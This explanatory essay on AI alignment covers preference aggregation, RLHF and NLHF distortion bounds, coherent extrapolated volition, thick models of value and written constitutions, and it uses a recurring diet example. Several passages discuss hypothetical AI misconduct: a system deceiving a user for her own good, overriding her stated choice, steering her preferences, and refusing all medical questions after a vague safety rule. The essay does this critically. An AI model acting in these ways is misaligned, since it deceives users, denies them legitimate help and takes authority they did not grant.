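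The weakness matters for language models because they produce many near-copies of the same answer. The same raters can produce different rewards depending on whether a batch has five evasive answers and one frank one, or five frank answers and one evasive one. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, though designers then have to define which answers count as similar. They also report that a reward model restricted to a simple formula can rank one answer above another even when every rater preferred the second. The formula has to fit all the comparisons at once, and it may get a unanimous one wrong to fit the rest.

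### How much average utility can be lost

A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers. In the example above, it is 4.0/1.8, or about 2.2. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out the worst-case distortion in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same parameter β, and that there are unlimited comparisons about a single prompt. A higher β means people's choices follow their utilities more reliably.

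No method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers. If people pick their worst answer over their best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and *D* is about 2.34. To see where the limit comes from, imagine that 1% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The other 99% get 0.0043 from every answer except the special one. At this β, every pair of answers then splits the population 50:50, so the data do not reveal which answer is special. Yet it is worth 0.01 on average, and the others only 0.0043.

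The problem gets worse as people choose more decisively (higher β). Their choices become nearly certain and reveal less about how strongly they prefer one option to another, so the bound grows roughly as β/2.

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves this bound without fitting a reward. It treats alignment as a game between two models, won by the one whose answer a random user prefers, and trains towards the strategy that no rival can beat more than half the time. With the three residents' rankings, that strategy would be to choose the canal, park and road with equal probability. The bound holds because the trained model must win at least half its comparisons even against the best possible model. Gölz and colleagues show that it could not do so if its average utility were less than 1/*D* of that model's.

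| Method | If training can change the model freely | If the model must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | *D*(β) | *D*(β) |
| RLHF | More than *D*(β), at most *D*(β)² | Can grow exponentially with β |

At β = 4.6, the upper limit for RLHF in the first column is about 5.5. The exponential result arises because RLHF may learn from comparisons that have little to do with the answers the model can choose between. In the proof, most of the data compare two answers with a popular third one that the starting model almost never gives. Since the trained model must stay close to the starting model, it can in practice choose only between the first two, and the fitted reward ranks them in the wrong order.

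Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the 2025 result is due to this mismatch, not to RLHF itself. They analyse a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and prove that when developers collect comparisons on the starting model's own answers, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. With a mismatch, some loss is unavoidable, but they describe it as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

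These bounds all describe worst cases in a model, and none was measured on a deployed chatbot. They also give everyone the same range of utilities and the same β, and so assume an answer to how the strength of different people's preferences should be compared. A person who is decisive by temperament looks the same in the data as one who cares a great deal.

### Other ways to choose a single answer

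NLHF would not help in the example of A and B. A wins 57% of comparisons, so always giving A is the strategy that no other can beat. RLHF would also always give A if it had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The distortion here is 2.2, which is consistent with the optimal worst-case guarantee. The table compares some other rules for cases where designers may let the system choose at random.

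| Rule | Chance of giving A | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or NLHF | 100% | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Highest average | 0% | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 1.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Best for the worst-off group | 77% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Each group gets its own answer | – | 3 | 10 | 5.8 |

*Random dictatorship* picks one person at random and follows her preference. It is the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which studies rules that give people no reason to misreport what they want. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because the rule ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, and a minority's chance of getting its way is proportional to its size. However, a system using this rule may sometimes follow someone with dreadful preferences.

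Other designers would protect the worst-off, in the spirit of Rawls. MaxMin-RLHF learns separate rewards for different groups and maximises the lowest. In the example, both groups get an average reward of 2.3, but this requires giving answer A, the majority's favourite, 77% of the time, because the majority gains so little from it. Protecting the worst-off therefore helps whichever group is hardest to please, and a group of 1% would have as much influence as one of 40%.

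A milder rule multiplies utilities instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but the product for one person from each half is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so the rule favours the first. In the case of A and B, maximising the product (counting each person once) also gives A 60% of the time. The rule's defenders could put more emphasis on its advantage of not needing a common unit, since doubling one person's scores doubles every product and leaves the choice unchanged. It does need a zero for each person.

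Neither rule can work from one comparison per person, because such data do not distinguish a population that is nearly indifferent from one that is sharply divided. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons each can be enough to identify the types of people in a population, under certain conditions. For example, suppose each user answers the same question twice, without simply repeating the first answer from memory. A user's two answers will match 51% of the time if everyone leans slightly towards A, but 95% of the time in the divided population. Repetition would hardly distinguish a preference of 10 units from one of 20, though, since both kinds of user nearly always give the same answer. To measure that difference, designers would have to ask what people would give up to get their way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that these alternatives make the aggregation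 rule more explicit, but that some of the work linking them to voting theory is still in preprint and is not settled practice.

### Different answers for different people

Only the rule in the last row of the table gives both groups their best results in the table. If the system can tell who wants A and who wants B, it doesn't need to choose between them.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single model that adjusts its answers to the groups a user belongs to. Training a separate model for each group would not work, because a user can belong to several groups but receive only one answer. With enough data, their method achieves the bound *D*(β) in every group at once, compared with the best single policy for that group. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the distortion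 approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 with NLHF. This means the worst-served group got about 93% of the best achievable utility with their method and 78% with NLHF.

Designers have to name the groups in advance, and they need more users as the smallest group gets smaller. The method also does not help if the groups do not predict what people want. Nationality, for example, would often be a poor choice because people within one country disagree so much.

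A system can offer several answers instead of guessing which one the user would prefer. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that a model offering *k* answers can ensure that, in at least *k*/(*k* + 1) of cases, the user likes one of them at least as much as the single answer from any rival model. That is 67% for two answers and 90% for nine, and no method can guarantee more. Drawing several answers from an NLHF model may not help, because such a model can settle on the majority's favourite and repeat it. Offering a choice works well for a poem or a recipe, but less well when the user wants advice because she can't judge the options herself.

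Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. More fundamentally, it solves the problem only when each person's answer affects nobody else. The table counts only the utility users get from their own answers. If the majority's favourite answer is a fluent slander of the minority, giving each group its preferred answer won't produce utilities of 3 and 10, because the majority's answer also harms the minority. Some choices can't be personalised at all, since a city can't build a canal for some residents and a road in the same place for others.

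Even preferences that concern only oneself can conflict. Suppose 100 cyclists each value the back streets at 7 and the canal path at 10 minus 0.1 for every rider on it. If each has a personal assistant that finds her the best route, the assistants will keep sending riders to the canal until 30 are there. The path is then worth 7, the same as the streets, and the total is 700. If only 15 used the canal, each of them would get 8.5, everyone else would still get 7, and the total would be 722.5. Assistants that each serve one rider would not produce this outcome. A system that served all the riders could, but it would have to decide which 15 get the quiet path. It would also send 15 more bicycles past the resident who can't sleep, and it could not work out how much her sleep is worth from the riders' preferences, even if it knew them perfectly.

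## Alternatives to satisfying present preferences

Some researchers conclude that a machine should not aim to satisfy the preferences people happen to have, and their proposals matter even when a decision affects only one person. Suppose that in March, Marta asks her AI assistant to help her keep to a diet, but doesn't ask it to refuse her anything. One Friday in May, she tells it to order a burger and chips.

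An assistant that satisfies Marta's present preference places the order, while one that enforces the preference she had in March does not, even though she never gave it permission to overrule her. Researchers have looked for something more basic than either request to guide the assistant: what Marta would want after more thought, what a good assistant should do for her, why she wanted the diet, or what a set of written principles requires.

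### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A does what Fred asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and proposes that an extremely capable AI system should act on the *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) of humankind.

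The system would model people's minds and work out how their wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further in each other's company. It would then act on the wishes that these extrapolated people strongly shared. This is not a majority vote, since a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky named three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy:

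- *Spread*: the result is unpredictable, because a person might come to want any of several things.
- *Muddle*: the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't.
- *Distance*: the result is hard to explain to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to accept some conclusions and might find others incomprehensible.

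If there is too much spread and muddle, the system should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

The best reason for using CEV is that designers may be wrong about morality. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. A list of principles written today might look as bad to later generations. CEV would let moral views improve as people learned facts and considered arguments, without designers having to know where that would lead. People who disagree about values could also accept the procedure in advance, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on an experiment to measure it.

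However, people who start from different views, or who meet the same arguments in a different order, may not converge. Yudkowsky himself thought that different possible future versions of Fred, after years of education, would probably design different AI systems. A commenter in the forum discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* expects a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian, who values only pleasure, to end up agreeing, because the commenter thinks Catholicism is false and would not survive reflection. A Catholic could make the same prediction in reverse, so this argument is reassuring only to people who are already confident about which view is false. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to treat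 alignment as a search for a hidden goal that all humanity shares.

Defenders of CEV reply that it doesn't need complete agreement. If people all want to avoid being killed by a machine but disagree about pizza toppings, the system should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. This reply works well for extreme dangers, but less well for a decision such as whether to fill in a canal, where leaving things alone also favours one side. Arbital adds that if no wishes cohere, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate them. But designers who kept trying new methods until one gave a sensible answer might only have found the first method whose flaws they couldn't see, a danger Arbital also acknowledges.

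The method of combining people's wishes can also go badly wrong. One idea is to let the extrapolated versions of people negotiate, with a randomly chosen person deciding everything if they fail to agree. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection that this could let a tiny minority take the entire future. Suppose that 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1, everyone else can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 if the talks fail. They would do slightly better by giving the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise to harm nobody, which is worth 0 to them.

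An assistant could extrapolate Marta's volition in the same way, although Yudkowsky did not design CEV for choices like takeaway orders. If she thinks the meal has 600 calories and it has 1,200, correcting her is like telling Fred where the diamond is. Concluding that she doesn't really want the burger is a larger inference. Suppose the assistant could simulate Marta thinking it over 100 times, and she kept to the diet in 55 of them and abandoned it in 45, depending on whether she listened first to her doctor or to a friend who had recovered from an eating disorder. This is a case of spread, so the assistant should give her the facts and let her decide. It must still assume that it can recognise which changes in her thinking would count as knowing more.

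Even a confident extrapolation could be dangerous. *Position* (2026) points out that a CEV system would deceive people for their own good if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve. For example, the assistant might falsely tell Marta that the burger restaurant had closed. *Position* therefore proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and competence, along with predictable rules, that no wish could override, however well extrapolated.

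### What a good assistant owes its user

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject four theses that together make up what they call the *preferentist* approach.

The first is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility or reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people make systematic errors and that some, like the woman deciding between a job abroad and living near an ageing parent, hold values they cannot put on one scale. Reward functions are also limited because they usually add up a separate score for each moment. Whether Friday's burger breaks Marta's diet depends on what she ate from Monday to Thursday, so a score for Friday's meal misses this unless designers include the earlier meals in the system's description of Friday. More fundamentally, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and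 a ranking of two meals does not record those reasons.

The second thesis is that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that designers should build and judge AI systems by this standard. Its defenders argue that a trader could exploit anyone who does otherwise. Suppose the woman who cannot rank her two options gives up an offer of the job abroad with a £1,000 bonus to stay near her parent, then agrees to leave after all for the same job without the bonus. She has lost £1,000, though neither exchange seemed worse to her than refusing it. But she can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She doesn't need a complete ranking to do this, so lacking one does not make her irrational. The theory also gives her no guidance on which preferences are worth having.

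Like Bob's recommender system, an assistant that maximises its total reward across all its tasks has an incentive to make people easier to satisfy, perhaps by steering them from diets to burgers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that rank outcomes within a task but have no preference about which tasks they receive. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this at scale.

The third thesis is that a system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible. They object that her preferences change, depend on other people and differ between contexts, so there may be no single set to satisfy. Some of her preferences may also be morally unacceptable. They allow that a learned reward can work well in a narrow task where people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries. Marta's order shows that such a task can easily stop being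 narrow.

The fourth thesis is that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people's answers may not measure what matters. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories, but this would not settle whether a company should offer one. They also argue that planning for all of humanity would require an impossible amount of computation. They add that no developer who answers to investors and a government has an incentive to build an impartial planner, and that anyone who did build one would hold enormous power.

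Ahmed and colleagues started from this critique in reviewing 94 influential alignment papers, most of which used preferences as a stand-in for values. They conclude that researchers often reduce value alignment to maximising utility, which separates values from the circumstances in which people hold them. The review is good evidence of how the field's best-known work treats values, but weaker evidence of what the researchers believe, since some may collect preferences only because they are easy to record.

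In place of the four theses, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each system follow norms suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which means not claiming to be certain of what a user wants, admitting when two options can't be ranked, giving the user's lasting values some priority over a passing request, and refusing to harm others on the user's behalf. RLHF already partly works this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, which concerns how an assistant should behave rather than what the raters want for themselves.

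The proposal is attractive because it requires people to agree on much less. For example, drivers who disagree about religion and politics can accept the same traffic rules without comparing how much each gains from a journey.

But people may disagree even about norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could use the norms people would agree to if they negotiated, and that people who cannot agree can often use separate systems. Separate systems work well for Marta's supper, which hardly affects anyone else. Relying on hypothetical agreement brings back much of the difficulty of CEV, since somebody has to predict the outcome of a negotiation that never took place. This approach would not easily settle what an assistant should tell a daughter whose family has arranged her marriage, because she and her family may disagree about what a good assistant would do.

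How Marta's assistant should act depends on its role. A restaurant's ordering system should take her order correctly, and mentioning her weight would be presumptuous. An assistant that agreed to help with her diet should remind her of it once, perhaps suggest a smaller meal, and then place the order if she still wants it. An assistant she had engaged as a coach might also ask on Saturday whether the plan was too strict. In each case, the assistant must assume that it has identified its role correctly and that Marta could accept the norms for that role. A company that sold both the assistant and the burgers would have an incentive to define the role narrowly.

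### Recording why people choose

A role gives an assistant general guidance, but it does not reveal what Marta hoped to get from her diet. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Full-Stack Alignment* that systems record such reasons in a structured form, which they call a *thick model of value*. A preference is thin because it only ranks one option above another. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure.

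Edelman and colleagues describe a "stack" that runs from individual users through AI systems and companies to markets and governments, and argue that information about values is lost on the way up. A person wants meaningful connection, a recommender system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each level may do its own job well while the original value is lost. They therefore want to reform institutions together with AI systems, for example by having an intermediary pay an AI company according to how much customers benefit, judged by the customers' own values.

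Their main working example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues tested in 2024 on a representative sample of 500 Americans. It has two stages:

- A language model interviews each participant about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what the participant would pay attention to in choosing a good answer. Some who began by wanting the model to quote the Bible against abortion went on to describe opportunities for the girl to consult mentors with more experience of life.
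- Participants then compare the values that emerged and judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one to another in that situation. The researchers combine these judgements into a graph and look for the values that participants judged wisest.

Most participants (89%) considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value had not won. This is encouraging for such a divisive subject, because participants who would have voted for opposite answers could often recognise each other's reasons. But a fair process can still reach a poor conclusion, and the figure does not measure how well an assistant would behave if developers trained it on the result. The interviewer was also a language model and may have influenced the answers. Edelman and colleagues criticise other methods for this same risk of mistaking a model's own suggestions for the user's values.

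Critics can also object that the structure brings in a moral theory. Klingefjord and colleagues count something as a value only if it is more than a means to an end, which excludes "acquiring wealth". Edelman and colleagues reply that they constrain the form of values and not their content, just as grammar constrains how people build sentences but not what they say. This reply is partly convincing, because designers who use preferences also have to decide whether addiction or misinformation should disqualify a choice, and thick models at least make such decisions visible. But a rule about form can still exclude things that matter to people. Somebody who grew up poor may care about having money in the bank for its own sake, and the interviewer would have to persuade him that he really cares about something else.

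Besides recording that Marta prefers salad to burgers on weekdays, the assistant might record that she wants to be fit enough to go hiking with her daughter and that she values long meals with friends. If she orders the burger because her brother is visiting for one evening, the meal serves something she cares about, and the assistant need not mention the diet. If she is eating alone after a miserable day at work, the assistant could ask whether she would like something else, or just some company. This is the most perceptive of the four responses, but it requires Marta to disclose much more about her life, and the assistant must assume that the reasons she gives are her real ones. If she says she is dieting for her health but is mainly afraid of her colleagues' remarks, the assistant will serve the wrong value.

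### Written principles

Thick models are still mostly theoretical, but AI developers already train systems on principles written in ordinary language. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles, and developers then train it on the revisions.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 consists largely of explanations, because the company wants the models to understand its reasons and use judgement. It absolutely prohibits only a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, puts more emphasis on an order of authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then those of the user.

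The best argument for written principles is that outsiders can read them. Anyone who thinks a company has struck the wrong balance can point to the sentence they disagree with and propose another, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers inside a reward model. Developers can also revise a text quickly, and current language models can apply it to situations its writers did not foresee.

Edelman and colleagues answer that a text leaves too much open to interpretation. Suppose a developer tells a model to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers because they would help the student pass, refuse because the student would learn more, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which of these to do, so different models, or the same model on different days, may respond differently. If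 the developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the model may start refusing all medical questions.

Defenders of written principles can reply that laws are texts too. Edelman and colleagues say law works better because it comes with precedents and procedures for interpreting it, but developers could supply these for written principles. The Model Spec already includes many worked examples, and OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's greater restraint to several changes, including training on examples of the Spec's principles.

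Developers have also invited the public to help write the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting set of principles, or constitution, also appeared in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public one showed less social bias on nine measures, and the two did about equally well in language, mathematics and helpfulness. Both models are now out of date, but the comparison is still useful because it isolates the effect of who wrote the principles.

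Public drafting does not necessarily make a text precise. One rule from the 2023 process was that the AI should be fun, which Edelman and colleagues regard as impossible to apply consistently. Public input also does not give the public control. In 2025 OpenAI compared the Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people from around the world, found that they largely agreed with it, and changed some passages where they disagreed, but the company chose the questions and decided which changes to make.

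Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider both a user's long-term well-being and her right to make decisions about her own life, and lean towards her right to decide when a legal activity endangers only herself. Claude should therefore order Marta's burger, perhaps after mentioning the diet. Under the Model Spec, the answer may depend on who built the product. If a weight-loss clinic runs the app and has instructed the model not to order food outside a patient's plan, that instruction would normally prevail, and Marta would have to order the burger herself. In both cases, the assistant must assume that its developer was entitled to strike this balance for her. It must also interpret words such as "well-being" for itself, so its own view of a good life can influence the answer.

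### The case for preferences

Each of these proposals gives somebody grounds to doubt that Marta really wants what she has ordered, and defenders of preferences worry about who that will be. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone who might interfere. Marta may know that the diet has been making her miserable, or that she skipped lunch, while her assistant may know only that she made a request in March and placed an order in May.

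The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who believe they know what people's "real" selves want can bully actual people in the name of those selves. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about human helpers, even though he invented coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He thought that people have a strong evolved tendency to interfere in others' lives "for their own good", and that nobody should claim to be following a person's volition if that person has heard the argument and still disagrees. But he would take different precautions with a powerful machine, and he saw little moral difference between shooting someone and giving them a genie that warns them about a fatal wish and then grants it.

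Preferences also help to catch mistakes, because the person who has them can complain. If an assistant that serves Marta's stated preferences orders the wrong meal, her complaint is evidence of a mistake. An assistant that serves an idealised Marta can attribute the same complaint to ignorance or a bad mood. Its designers would then need some other way to find out that their picture of her was wrong. A company that had defined the assistant's role, or written its principles, could likewise tell her that the assistant had behaved as a good assistant should.

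Marta expressed two preferences, and respect for her judgement does not determine which one to follow. This defence can also protect people who take advantage of her. If a delivery company sends her an advertisement when her resolve is usually weakest, it can truthfully say that she chose the burger. Even Harsanyi, a firm defender of preferences, idealised them to some extent. He held that only a person's own wants can determine what is good for her, but he meant the wants she would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully.

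What would be good for Marta and who should decide on Friday evening are separate questions. Her request in March, her reasons for it and her likely regrets are all evidence about what would be good for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly treat preferences as information about a person's values. But good evidence about her interests does not give the assistant authority over her supper. The assistant can correct her estimate of the calories, remind her of the diet and then order the burger. One burger does little harm, and she can return to the diet on Saturday. If she wants more resistance next time, she can ask for it in advance.

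This argument is much weaker when a mistake would be irreversible, or when other people would suffer the consequences. Marta's right to choose her own supper does not give cyclists a right to keep a resident awake. The cyclists and the resident need a rule that both can accept, and none of the four proposals guarantees that such a rule exists.
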